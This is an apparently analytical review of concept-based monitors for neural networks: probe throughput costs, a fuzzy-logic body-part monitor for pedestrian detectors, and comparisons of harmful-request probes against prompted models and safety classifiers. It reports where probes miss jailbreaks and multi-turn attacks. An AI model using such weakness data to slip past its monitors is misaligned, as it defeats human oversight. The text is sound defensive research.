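Some rules are harder to understand than the one for support tickets. For example, a rule for deciding whether a passage answers a question includes features described as crisis terminology and phrases about social activism. An engineer can read the rule but would have trouble explaining why it works. The feature descriptions are also machine-generated and sometimes wrong.

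To measure the overhead of monitoring, Spanioli and David ran each type of classifier on a single GPU inside vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The table gives the results for 1,000 classifiers with access to all layers and tokens. "Cache" is the share of the usual memory left for storing intermediate results of earlier tokens, which limits how many conversations the server can handle at once. "Throughput" is tokens produced per second, relative to the same server without monitors.

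| 1,000 classifiers of one type | Weights | Memory per request | Cache | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, activations kept to the end | 287 MiB | 588 KiB | 76.5% | 85.1% |
| Linear, updated layer by layer | 287 MiB | 3.9 KiB | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| Multilayer | 4,594 MiB | 588 KiB | 68.5% | 81.3% |
| Linear on selected autoencoder features | 1,541 MiB | 439 KiB | 72.2% | 66.1% |
| GateWatch | 27 MiB | 0.98 KiB | 99.8% | 97.1% |

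The first two rows use the same 1,000 linear models. In the first, the server keeps the average activation of every layer until the pass ends, or 42 × 3,584 four-byte numbers per request. In the second, it updates 1,000 running logits as each layer finishes and keeps only those. This change recovers more than 10 percentage points of throughput. Storing the activations of all 42 layers reduced throughput by 7.2% even before any classifier used them.

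GateWatch kept 97% to 98% of the throughput with every type of access that Spanioli and David tried. It also had the smallest increase in 99th-percentile time per token across requests. With eight requests arriving per second, the increase was 5.5%, compared with 8.4% for the linear models updated layer by layer, 23.7% for the multilayer classifiers and 95.5% for the ones on selected autoencoder features.

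However, ordinary linear models are the better choice for a single layer and the last token, unless the operator needs readable rules. A thousand of them took 6.8 MiB and kept 98% of the throughput, while GateWatch took 26 MiB and kept 97.6%. Logistic regression on the raw activations of layer 20 also reached 83.76% accuracy on the 24 tasks, higher than GateWatch with access to the whole network.

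Most of the classifiers in these throughput measurements did nothing useful. Only 48 of the 1,000 GateWatch rules came from real tasks, and Spanioli and David made the others by swapping in different features. The competing classifiers had random weights on every layer except layer 20. Random weights take as long to multiply as trained ones, so the throughput figures should hold for real monitors on the same hardware. But nobody has yet shown that 1,000 useful concept models can run together on live traffic.

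## A worked case: checking a pedestrian detector against rules about body parts

A detector that misses a half-hidden pedestrian may still have detected an arm or a leg in one of its layers. Schwalbe and colleagues built a monitor for this kind of error using the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. The monitor raises an alarm when the concept models find a body part where the detector reports no person. It needs no labels while running because it only compares outputs of the same network.

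The monitor was tested on Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, which is about a third the size of Mask R-CNN, using MS COCO photographs held out from training. Linear concept models for eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle each read one layer of the detector. The monitor combines their scores with the person boxes using a few arithmetic operations per pixel.

### One pixel through the rule

For each pixel, the monitor computes a, the degree to which the pixel shows a body part, and b, the degree to which it belongs to a detected person. To get a, it enlarges the five concept masks to the size of the picture and combines them with "or". To get b, it gives every pixel inside a predicted person box that box's confidence score, and every other pixel 0.

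Ordinary logic only combines statements that are true or false. Fuzzy logic allows any truth value from 0 to 1 and replaces "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic that gives the usual answers for 0 and 1. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, but there are several ways to define "and" and "or". The rule "if there is a body part, there is a person" means the same as "there is no body part, or there is a person". The alarm value is the truth value of the rule's negation, "there is a body part and no person".

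| Logic | x or y | Alarm value |
|---|---|---|
| Product | x + y − xy | a(1 − b) |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, x + y) | max(0, a − b) |
| Gödel | max(x, y) | min(a, 1 − b) |
| Boolean with threshold t | 1 if x ≥ t or y ≥ t | 1 if a ≥ t and b < t |

For example, a pixel might lie on a hand that reaches out from behind a parked car. The arm model gives it 0.6, the wrist model 0.5 and the other three 0. The pixel is inside a person box that the detector scored at only 0.1. In product logic, a is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, so the alarm value is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Łukasiewicz logic gives a = 1 and an alarm value of 0.9, and Gödel logic gives 0.6 for both. At a threshold of 0.5, all three logics raise an alarm, as does Boolean logic. If the detector had scored the box at 0.95, no alarm value would exceed 0.05.

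The 0.8 isn't a probability, even if both concept models are perfectly calibrated. The product formula for "or" assumes independent events, but Schwalbe and colleagues drew their arm masks from shoulder to wrist, so nearly every wrist pixel is also an arm pixel. The chance that the pixel shows an arm or a wrist is then about 0.6. The alarm value therefore still needs its own threshold.

Boolean logic has a different weakness here, because it applies the same threshold t to both body parts and people. Suppose an operator lowers t to 0.2 to catch faint body parts. A pixel with a clear arm (0.9) and a doubtful person box (0.25) then causes no alarm, since 0.25 now counts as a person. Product logic gives this pixel an alarm value of 0.68.

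Fuzzy logic also offers a second definition of "if a, then b", which in the product version is b/a whenever b is smaller than a. This definition can produce high alarm values on empty background. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.001, the rule's truth value is only 0.05, so the alarm value is 0.95, whereas the formula in the table gives an alarm value of 0.02. Schwalbe and colleagues tried this definition and got many false alarms, even after setting all concept scores below 0.005 to zero.

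To decide about a whole picture, the monitor averages the alarm values in every window of 33 by 33 pixels and takes the highest average. The window is about as tall as a typical head in the test pictures. A single stray pixel with an alarm value of 1 adds less than 0.001 to a window's average.

The averaging also helps at the edges of people. The concept masks come from coarse grids, so they often extend beyond the person box, and the part outside looks like a limb with no person attached. The researchers also tried accepting a person anywhere within 12 pixels of the limb. This improved the pixel-level results but took so much memory that they required a person at the same pixel in the main tests.

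### Which loss gives usable scores

The rule needs comparable scores from all five concept models, so Schwalbe and colleagues compared three training losses, each with and without the Laplace approximation. The losses were plain cross-entropy, a balanced cross-entropy that gives body-part pixels extra weight, and the Dice loss, which rewards overlap between the masks. The table gives averages over the five body parts on Mask R-CNN. MCE is the largest gap between score and frequency in any bin.

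| Training loss | MCE | MCE with Laplace | sIoU at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.146 | 0.140 | 0.30 |
| Dice | 0.621 | 0.451 | 0.27 |
| Balanced cross-entropy | 0.879 | 0.772 | 0.12 |

The choice of loss affected calibration far more than the correction afterwards. Models trained with plain cross-entropy and left uncorrected were much better calibrated than corrected models trained with either of the other losses, and their masks were at least as good. The Laplace approximation changed the MCE of the cross-entropy models by 0.006, while the values for single body parts varied by about 0.08.

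The ECE would have been misleading about the Dice loss, because background pixels dominate this average. It was only 0.010 before the Laplace approximation and 0.001 after it, when at least one bin was still off by 0.45.

With the balanced cross-entropy, the Laplace approximation nearly doubled the sIoU at the best threshold, from 0.115 to 0.228. In theory, a correction that keeps the order of the scores can't change this value. The approximation therefore either reordered the pixels or spread out scores that had bunched up near 1, where it is hard to find a threshold that separates them.

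### Body parts compared with persons

The next table sets the concept models trained with plain cross-entropy beside the detectors' own person output. All values are sIoU.

| | Mask R-CNN, threshold 0.5 | Mask R-CNN, best threshold | EfficientDet, threshold 0.5 | EfficientDet, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist | 0.119 | 0.184 | 0.069 | 0.150 |
| Ankle | 0.132 | 0.210 | 0.059 | 0.142 |
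| Arm | 0.254 | 0.330 | 0.242 | 0.305 |
| Leg | 0.264 | 0.326 | 0.246 | 0.310 |
| Eye | 0.424 | 0.436 | 0.296 | 0.340 |
| Person | 0.810 | | 0.684 | |

Much of the gap between 0.12 and 0.81 comes from the measurement rather than the concept models. For persons, the test compares boxes with boxes, which are large, simple shapes, and the background in their corners counts as "person" on both sides. The reference masks for body parts are rough lines and discs, only 5% of the person's height across, and sIoU penalizes errors heavily on such small shapes. The researchers also treated joints as absent if the annotators had marked them as hidden, so a concept model scores lower when it continues an arm behind a bag.

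Some of the gap is surely real, because training adjusted millions of weights in the detector to find people, while each concept model can only weight the channels of one layer. But these figures aren't enough to separate the two causes. A fair test would need either hand-drawn outlines for both or a separate network trained on the same body-part masks, and the study has neither.

Mask R-CNN is a better detector than EfficientDet, has better concept models, and broke the rule less often. Averaged over all pixels, the alarm value in product logic was 0.008 for Mask R-CNN and 0.018 for EfficientDet, and EfficientDet did worse under every version of the formula. This fits the idea that a good detector represents body parts well and uses them consistently, but two networks are a small sample.

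### How well the alarms find errors

At the pixel level, an error is a pixel that lies inside a true person box but that the detector didn't assign to a person. The monitor's AUROC for detecting these errors ranged from 0.829 to 0.834 on Mask R-CNN and from 0.840 to 0.847 on EfficientDet, depending on the logic and calibration.

Some of this comes from the person boxes alone. A pixel inside a confident box can't be an error by this definition, and its alarm value is always low. Mask R-CNN's pixel accuracy of 0.956 and sIoU of 0.81 imply that such boxes cover about a fifth of all pixels. Ranking only those pixels correctly would give an AUROC of about 0.6. The concept models must account for the rest, a considerable contribution given that they can't mark a missed torso.

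The results for whole pictures are weaker, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.63 for Mask R-CNN and 0.67 to 0.70 for EfficientDet. A picture counts as faulty if errors fill at least half of some 33-by-33-pixel window, as they did in 27.7% of the 2,693 test pictures.

A picture can count as faulty even if the detector missed no pedestrians. It is enough for a predicted box to fall 17 pixels short along one side, which is 4% of the width of the 400-pixel pictures that Mask R-CNN received. The share of faulty pictures also depends heavily on the size of the window. It would be 70% with a window of 9 pixels and 95% with a window of one pixel. At least 95% of the test pictures must therefore contain people, so the study can't show how often the monitor would raise an alarm on an empty road.

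Schwalbe and colleagues summarise precision P and recall R by the F-score

F_β = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

where β = 1 gives the usual F1. F10 depends mostly on recall and F0.1 mostly on precision. For each score they report the value at the best threshold on the test pictures. One of the available thresholds is zero, at which the monitor raises an alarm on every picture, so the best value can never be lower than what this useless monitor gets. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the share of faulty pictures, π. That makes it a good yardstick:

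F_β (alarm on every picture) = (1 + β²) · π / (β² · π + 1)

With π = 0.277, this gives an F1 of 0.43 and an F10 of 0.975. The monitor's best F1 on Mask R-CNN was 0.466. Its F10 was also 0.975 in every version tested, so the high F10 is not evidence that the monitor works.

The study doesn't report the share π of faulty pictures separately for EfficientDet, but it does report an F10 of 0.993. If this value also comes from an alarm on every picture, then 101π/(100π + 1) = 0.993 and π is about 0.58, or between 0.57 and 0.60 allowing for rounding. If the monitor did better than an alarm on every picture, π would be lower. EfficientDet is the weaker detector, but it also received larger pictures, 640 pixels wide, in which the same relative error covers more pixels.

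| | Mask R-CNN, monitor | Mask R-CNN, every picture | EfficientDet, monitor | EfficientDet, every picture (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F0.1 | 0.492 | 0.28 | 0.899 | 0.59 |
| F1 | 0.466 | 0.43 | 0.755 | 0.74 |
| F10 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

The monitor is useful only in the first row, where precision matters most. Schwalbe and colleagues report two operating points for EfficientDet that illustrate this. At one, the monitor finds at least 98% of the faulty pictures with a precision of at least 60%. This is little better than raising an alarm on every picture, which would find all the faulty ones with a precision of about 58%. At the other, it finds only 10% of the faulty pictures, but at least 95% of its alarms are correct. If about 1,570 of the test pictures are faulty, that is about 157 correct alarms and 8 false ones.

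On Mask R-CNN, even the most cautious setting is much less reliable. F0.1 never exceeds 0.492, so any threshold that catches at least a tenth of the faulty pictures has a precision of at most about 51%. The study's claim that a single rule can uncover a substantial share of detection errors is true of recall, but for most thresholds it gives little indication of whether an alarm is worth acting on.

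Calibration brought small gains. In Łukasiewicz logic, it raised EfficientDet's AUROC for whole pictures from 0.690 to 0.695, while Mask R-CNN's stayed at 0.632. The gain was largest when the alarm threshold was left at 0.5, where EfficientDet's F1 rose from 0.557 to 0.592. Schwalbe and colleagues call the improvements consistent, although a few values stayed the same or fell slightly. With this many pictures, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01. The differences between AUROCs are more certain because they were measured on the same pictures, but Schwalbe and colleagues give no confidence intervals for them.

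Fuzzy logic helped more than calibration, again mainly when the threshold was not tuned. At a threshold of 0.5, the F1 on Mask R-CNN was 0.146 with Boolean logic and up to 0.295 with fuzzy logic. At the best thresholds, the two were almost equal (0.458 and 0.466). The best threshold was always far from 0.5, so a team with a few hundred labelled pictures would gain more from tuning it than from adding fuzzy logic or calibration.

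### The reverse rule

A second rule, "a person should have a body part", targets the opposite error, where the detector predicts a person box but there is no person. The monitor checks each predicted box for body parts. A box counts as wrong if its score is above 0.5 and true person boxes cover less than 20% of it. By this definition, 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's boxes and 0.03% of EfficientDet's were wrong.

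Because errors are so rare, raising an alarm on every box works poorly. On Mask R-CNN, it would give an F1 of 0.03 and an F10 of 0.62, while the monitor reached 0.25 and 0.85, with an AUROC of 0.93. An F1 of 0.25 still means that most of the monitor's alarms are wrong, that it misses most errors, or both. On EfficientDet, where only 3 boxes in 10,000 were wrong, the best F1 was 0.12.

The AUROC may overstate the monitor's performance here too. The alarm value can't exceed the box's score, and a box with a score below 0.5 is by definition never wrong. If the test included many such boxes, as the very low error rates suggest, the monitor got those right regardless of whether it detected body parts.

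### What limits the monitor

Schwalbe and colleagues name several limits. The monitor depends on the quality of its concept models, which may have learned from biased examples or from a layer that doesn't represent the concept well. The rules are based on human assumptions about anatomy, so the monitor could protect some people less well than others. An inconsistency is not necessarily an error. The test data have to represent the situations in which the system will be used. They also regard the conversion of boxes into masks and the fixed window size as first attempts that could be improved.

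The monitor can also only catch errors that arise after the layer it reads, because its concept models use activations from the same network it is checking. If fog or an unusual coat keeps an early layer from registering a person at all, the concept model can't detect an arm, and the monitor raises no alarm.

In the pictures with the lowest consistency, Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small around people when an object in front split the view of them in two, and it confused features of people with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered. A monitor with many false alarms is still useful for finding such errors, because a developer can look through a few dozen pictures and then add similar cases to the training data.

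In a car, an alarm has to trigger an automatic response. Schwalbe's thesis suggests that it could start an alternative computation or lower the confidence that later parts of the system place in the detection. Since each alarm has a location, the car could also ignore alarms far from its path. Nobody has tested any of this with the body-part monitor. Its results come from single everyday photographs, not driving videos, and the University of Lübeck's project page *Runtime Verification of Computer Vision Deep Neural Networks against Symbolic Constraints* lists the study as a preprint.

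### Later monitors for vision

One response to shared failures is to take the concepts from a different network. *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that cuts each predicted box out of the picture and passes it to a small separate classifier. This classifier scores ten parts, such as head, leg, wheel and licence plate, then uses these scores alone to classify the box as a person or a car. If the result differs from the detector's, the monitor raises an alarm. A team can keep the same monitor when it replaces the detector, which isn't possible with concept models trained on one network's activations. But the monitor only checks boxes the detector has drawn, so it can't find pedestrians the detector missed.

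The separate classifier recognised 89% of persons in clean pictures, but only about 35% when the pictures had simulated fog, blur or even a change in brightness. Keser and colleagues put a filter in front of it that keeps edges and discards colour, which raised recognition on the altered pictures to between 65% and 86%, depending on the disturbance.

The monitor initially caught 1% of another detector's wrong pedestrian boxes on street scenes from the KITTI dataset. After the researchers fine-tuned it on labelled boxes from about 3,700 pictures, it caught 95%, with a precision of 72%. For cars, recall rose from 7% to 56% and precision fell from 96% to 81%. The pedestrian result is hard to judge because the paper doesn't report what share of the detector's pedestrian boxes were wrong. If 70% were wrong, an alarm on every box would do about as well.

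Schwalbe and colleagues' formula treats the scores of a weak wrist model and a much better eye model in the same way. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) instead uses yes-or-no predictions and weighs each by the predictor's error rates on labelled images. Suppose an arm predictor says yes on 60% of the pictures with an arm and on 5% of those without. A yes then counts 12 to 1 in favour of an arm, while a no counts only 2.4 to 1 against it. The method uses these weights to work out which of several given rules a picture satisfies. It is meant for explaining pictures, but the same weighting would suit a monitor whose concept models differ in accuracy as much as those for eyes and wrists.

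*Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) gives weights to the rules themselves. It computes how likely a set of concept outputs is under all the weighted rules together, and uses this to detect tampering with the input. The paper notes that even the concepts found in untouched pictures rarely satisfy every rule, so its monitor tolerates violations of rules with low weight. For body parts, this would allow a strict rule about eyes alongside a lenient one about wrists. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, use rules before a network is deployed. They search for tiny changes to a picture that make the network violate a rule about concepts, and aim to make it more robust.

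A monitor with hand-written rules can catch only the errors that somebody has thought of. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) instead learns which patterns are typical. For each detection, the method computes how much every channel of a layer contributed, and it clusters the results from the training data. A new detection far from the nearest cluster centre has an unusual pattern of contributions. The "concepts" are single channels, which people interpret afterwards by looking at example pictures, so the method needs no concept labels, but there may be no channel for "arm".

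Several monitors from 2026 look for missed objects without named concepts. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) compares a detector's features with those of a large general-purpose vision model, and is trained directly to predict whether the detector has missed a person. This target is closer to what a driver cares about than a broken rule or a misplaced box edge. *TRIM* (2026) monitors detectors that work on laser scans, using statistics of their activations over several frames. Schwalbe and colleagues had left the use of multiple frames to future work. *TRIM* also cites evidence that early layers are the most informative for laser scans because their finer grids suit sparse points, whereas later layers had worked best for body parts in photographs.

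Monitors based on vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, can check a car's planned path instead of its detections. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the model receives a camera picture with the planned path drawn into it, and the monitor answers "safe", "unsafe" or both. The goal is to guarantee that the monitor leaves out "unsafe" for at most a chosen share of the unsafe paths, such as 5%. A monitor that always answered "unsafe" would also meet this condition, so a second goal is to keep false alarms as low as possible.

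*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) applies a similar consistency check to driving models that write out their reasoning before they choose a path. A language model judges whether the reasoning and the path match. The best version also gave the judge the path's position relative to the lanes. False alarms were common, and some unsafe paths matched their reasoning. Similarly, a detector that misses both a pedestrian and all of the pedestrian's limbs doesn't break the rule about body parts.

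## Accuracy against the main network and separate classifiers

Researchers compare concept models for text with two alternatives, and the results are easy to confuse. One alternative is to run the main network a second time with a prompt such as "Does this request ask for attack code?" and use its answer. Both detectors depend on the same network, but only the concept model is trained on labelled examples. It can be more accurate simply because its training examples show where the labellers draw the line between harmful and harmless.

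The second comparison is with a separate classifier trained on the same labels. It tests whether a linear model with a few thousand weights, applied to a large network's activations, can match a smaller network with all its weights trained for the task. Some studies instead prompt an unrelated model. This can't replace the comparison with either the main network or a trained classifier, because the prompted model has no access to the main network's activations and wasn't trained on the labels. The evidence here comes from language models, since a pedestrian detector can't answer prompts.

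### Prompting the main network

Kramár and colleagues trained concept models on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared them with three prompted Gemini models, including Flash itself. These requests are hard to detect because security staff and students send very similar ones for legitimate reasons. The training set had about 3,200 prompts, nearly all short. The nine test sets deliberately differ from it and include ordinary traffic, harmless security questions, attacks that build up over several turns, and jailbreaks, which are attacks worded to get past a model's safeguards.

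The study sums up each detector in one number, a weighted average of its error rates eᵢ on the nine sets:

E = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The stated weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. False alarms on ordinary traffic have the largest weight because real attacks are very rare.

However, the reported errors fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not 5. For prompted Flash, the false alarm rates add up to 1.0% over the two sets of ordinary traffic and 33.8% over the two sets of security questions, and the miss rates add up to 57.5% over the five sets of attacks. With a weight of 2 for misses, the error is (50 × 1.0 + 2 × 33.8 + 2 × 57.5)/114, or 2.04%, the published figure. With a weight of 5, it would be 3.1%.

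The next table gives the published errors and two recalculations from the published rates. One uses the stated weight of 5. The other keeps the weight of 2 but leaves out the two sets of very long prompts, which are a separate difficulty. The "selected" concept model is the one that averages over windows of 10 tokens.

| Detector | Published error | With a weight of 5 | Without long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
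| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| Selected concept model | 2.64% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| Attention concept model | 3.53% | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71% | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| Linear concept model, mean | 6.18% | 12.3% | 7.8% |

The main network is the best detector in every column, but the selected concept model comes close and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Kramár and colleagues write that a variant of the concept model outperforms all the prompted models, but the variant's published error of 2.50% is higher than that of both Flash and Pro. The error bars are wide and overlap, so the order of the leading detectors is uncertain.

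The plain linear model ranks 13th of the 16 detectors in the full results. It does well on short, direct attacks, missing 13.7%, compared with 8.6% for Flash and 16.0% for Pro. It fails on disguised attacks, missing 70% of the jailbreaks (Flash misses 9%) and 63% of the attacks spread over several turns (Flash misses 14%). It also raises about 350 false alarms (1.05%) on the 33,132 short prompts from ordinary traffic, compared with about 100 (0.3%) for Flash.

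These figures may make linear models look worse than they are. Kramár and colleagues fitted all their concept models with the same software, which they had tuned for models with at least ten times as many weights. On public data sets with the open model Gemma 2 9B, the linear model fitted with this software had a median AUROC of 0.814, while ordinary logistic regression had 0.944 in results they took from Kantamneni and colleagues' *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Some of the 6.18% error may therefore come from poor fitting.

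The comparison with the prompted models is also uneven, because the researchers tuned each concept model's threshold on validation data to minimise the weighted error, whereas a prompted model answers yes or no and has no threshold to tune. They tried eight other prompts and found no significant improvement, so careless wording probably didn't hurt the prompted results. But Google's researchers were testing Google's own models on mostly private data, and outsiders can't repeat the main experiment.

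### Classifiers trained on the same labels

None of the prompted models in the Gemini study had been trained on the study's labels. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic did train separate classifiers for comparison, fine-tuning models of several sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet family to detect requests about biological weapons. The smaller ones cost about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much to run as the largest model, which served as the main network.

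All the detectors learned from the same set of roughly 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 dangerous questions disguised in various ways and 2,500 attacks that people had written against an earlier safeguard. The harmless test prompts included many that sound dangerous.

The researchers plotted the true positive rate against the logarithm of the false positive rate, from 0.1% to 10%, and measured the area under that curve. They chose this over the ordinary AUROC because most of the AUROC's area comes from false positive rates too high for any real service. On the logarithmic scale, the stretch from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the one from 1% to 10%. A detector that found 40% of attacks throughout the lower stretch and 80% throughout the upper one would therefore average 60%. On the ordinary scale it would average 76%, because the upper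 stretch is ten times as long.

By this measure, a linear concept model with a moving average fell between the separate classifiers with 2% and 9% compute overhead. The same weights applied to the plain mean over all tokens did worse than the smallest classifier. The pooling rule therefore mattered at least as much as a threefold change in the size of a separate classifier.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried a monitor between a linear concept model and a full classifier in size. They copied the main network's final layer and retrained only the copy. The copy takes the activations from the layer below, along with a question appended to the request, and learns to complete the answer with "harmful" or "not". The main network keeps its own final layer, so its answers don't change. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, one layer has roughly 200 million weights, compared with 4,097 for a linear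 concept model.

The retrained layer slightly outperformed the separate classifier that uses 25% as much compute as the main network. The retrained layer uses about 4%, mostly to process the appended question. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement. The compute figures for the concept models and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential.

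The experiment may have weakened the separate classifiers by training each small model on an amount of text proportional to its size. A company that wanted a cheap classifier for heavy use would train a small model for much longer, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this could shift the comparison in favor of separate classifiers. The attackers also had no access to the concept models and were not trying to fool them.

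In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues compared their all-layer linear model on Claude Sonnet 4 with two fine-tuned separate classifiers, one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and one about a third of that size. They set each detector's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. This kept false alarms equal, so they could compare the detectors by how many attacks got through.

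The test data were about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed to the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the concept model. It beat the smaller classifier and almost matched the one based on Haiku 4.5.

The concept model and the separate classifiers refused equally often on WildChat, but the concept model raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. A chemistry department would probably notice this difference, but it wouldn't show up on WildChat, which consists mostly of everyday conversations.

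The concept model and the classifiers also made different mistakes. The two classifiers' rankings of the attacks by score were more similar to each other than to the concept model's. Averaging the logits of the concept model and the Haiku classifier let fewer attacks through than either detector alone. The researchers chose the weights for this average on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

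### What a curved boundary adds

An operator with computation to spare can replace the flat boundary with a curved one. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, do this by adding products of activation entries to the logit. Products can express the striped-animal concept that defeated every linear model. With one of the two entries equal to 1 for striped animals, and both or neither for the others, the logit

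z = h₁ + h₂ − 2h₁h₂ − 0.5

is 0.5 for tigers and zebras and −0.5 for lions and cows.

A separate weight for every product would require far too many weights. Gemma 3 27B has activations of 5,376 numbers, which form about 29 million ordered pairs and 155 billion ordered triples. Oldfield and colleagues instead build the products from powers of a few learned directions u:

z = b + w · h + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · h)ᵏ

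where k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. Powers of directions are enough to make products. For example, h₁h₂ equals ¼(h₁ + h₂)² − ¼(h₁ − h₂)². The full formula has about 1.4 million weights on Gemma 3 27B, compared with 5,377 for the linear model.

The researchers train the linear part first, then freeze it and train the squared terms, then freeze those and train the cubed terms, and so on. Evaluation can then stop at any degree and still give a usable score, and stopping at the first degree gives exactly the linear model.

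A linear model, a multilayer model and the full polynomial were trained on WildGuardMix, a collection of about 87,000 harmful and harmless prompts, and tested on 1,700 others. The input for each prompt was the mean activation over its tokens. The table gives each model's F1 score in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Main network | Linear | Multilayer | Degree five | Gain of degree five over linear |
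|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

Both kinds of curved boundary improve the scores only slightly. With 1,700 test prompts, each score has a sampling error of close to one point, although differences between scores on the same prompts are somewhat more reliable. Choosing a better layer can help more. On Llama-3.1-8B, the linear model's F1 was 83.17 at layer 20 and 85.23 at layer 10, while the polynomial's gain over the linear model at any one layer was less than a point.

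Gains were larger than average for some kinds of harm. On Gemma 3 27B, the polynomial was almost 10 points more accurate than the linear model on prompts about private information and social stereotypes. These are the best results among many categories, each tested on only some of the prompts, so chance may have inflated them.

The gain was also larger on ToxicChat, which uses different labeling rules. The linear model found 78.7% of the toxic prompts and flagged 12.5% of the harmless ones, while the polynomial found 82.2% and flagged 8.0%. Since the polynomial was better on both measures, changing the linear model's threshold wouldn't make it match the polynomial. Both models had low precision, partly because of the labels. For example, the polynomial and a multilayer model both flagged a request for a love story "where the girl dies", which is labeled harmless in ToxicChat.

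Oldfield and colleagues also compared outside models with their concept models on one layer of Gemma 3 27B. On WildGuardMix, the linear model had an F1 of 86.9 and the polynomial model had 88.5. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, reached 86.6 with a prompt, and Claude 3 Haiku reached 83.2. Two separate safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, reached 76.9 and 69.9.

This comparison is weak, and Oldfield and colleagues call it preliminary. They had trained the concept models, but not the outside models, on tens of thousands of prompts from the same collection as the test set. They had not optimised the prompt, and both commercial models date from 2024. The results show that a linear model can learn to predict WildGuardMix's harm labels with very little compute, but not that it detects harm in general better than Llama Guard.

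### What combining positions adds

The polynomial and multilayer models in that study received only one averaged activation per prompt. Concept models that combine activations across positions more carefully gain more accuracy. In the Gemini study, replacing the linear model with an attention model cut the error on short and multi-turn prompts from 7.8% to 3.6%. The improvement can't all be attributed to attention, because the attention model also contains a small multilayer network and the linear baseline may have been badly fitted.

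Logistic regression on Gemma 2 9B is a sounder baseline. Its median AUROC was 0.944, compared with 0.975 for the attention model. The gain varied by task. Both methods scored 0.98 at identifying news items about politics, but the attention model scored 0.94 at judging whether an everyday action was morally wrong, compared with 0.83 for logistic regression. Nearly every word in a news item reflects its topic, while a moral judgement can depend on how two details in a story relate to each other.

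*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) presents a way to combine information from different token positions using the draft module that many language models already have for speculative decoding. This small module speeds up generation by guessing the next few tokens, which the main network then checks in one pass. In the Qwen3.5 models, the draft module is a single layer trained alongside the main network. It takes the main network's last activations as input, applies attention to the whole text, and keeps intermediate results in memory for every earlier token.

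The draft module normally receives the embedding of the latest token, the vector that represents it, and predicts what comes next. Zhang and colleagues replace this embedding with a learned vector. The module still attends to the whole text, but the learned vector steers it towards evidence for the concept. A linear classifier then turns the module's output into a score. On Qwen3.5-9B, training adjusts only the learned vector and the classifier's weights, about 8,200 numbers. The researchers estimate that each additional concept adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the main network.

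The table shows their results on Qwen3.5-27B as percent accuracy. The multilayer model reads only the last token's activation, while MultiMax takes maxima over all tokens. GPT-5.4-mini is a small commercial model that answered one prompt per task.

| Task | Multilayer, last token | MultiMax | Draft module | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User contradicts the operator's instructions | 81.7 | 93.5 | 91.3 | 80.3 |
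| Reasoning goes round in circles | 88.5 | 89.5 | 90.5 | 51.5 |
| Reasoning explores several hypotheses | 74.5 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 53.0 |
| Prompt is unsafe | 75.0 | 77.8 | 76.2 | 78.1 |

Zhang and colleagues did not test a plain linear model, so the gain over one is unknown. The gain over the multilayer model is about 10 points on contradictions and on exploring hypotheses, and 1 to 2 points on the other two tasks. The test sets had only 200 to 500 examples, so the differences between MultiMax and the draft module could easily be due to chance, although gains of 10 points are unlikely to be.

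The choice of layer may also explain part of these gains. MultiMax reads a middle layer, while the multilayer model reads the last one, which mainly serves to predict the next token. A multilayer model on the middle layer might have done better.

GPT-5.4-mini's poor scores on the two reasoning tasks are weak evidence about prompting in general. A larger model, GPT-5.4, labelled each piece of reasoning, and the concept models were trained on nearly 5,000 of these labels. GPT-5.4-mini had to guess how the larger model would label borderline cases. On unsafe-prompt detection, where the labels come from a separate data set, GPT-5.4-mini did at least as well as the draft module at its default setting.

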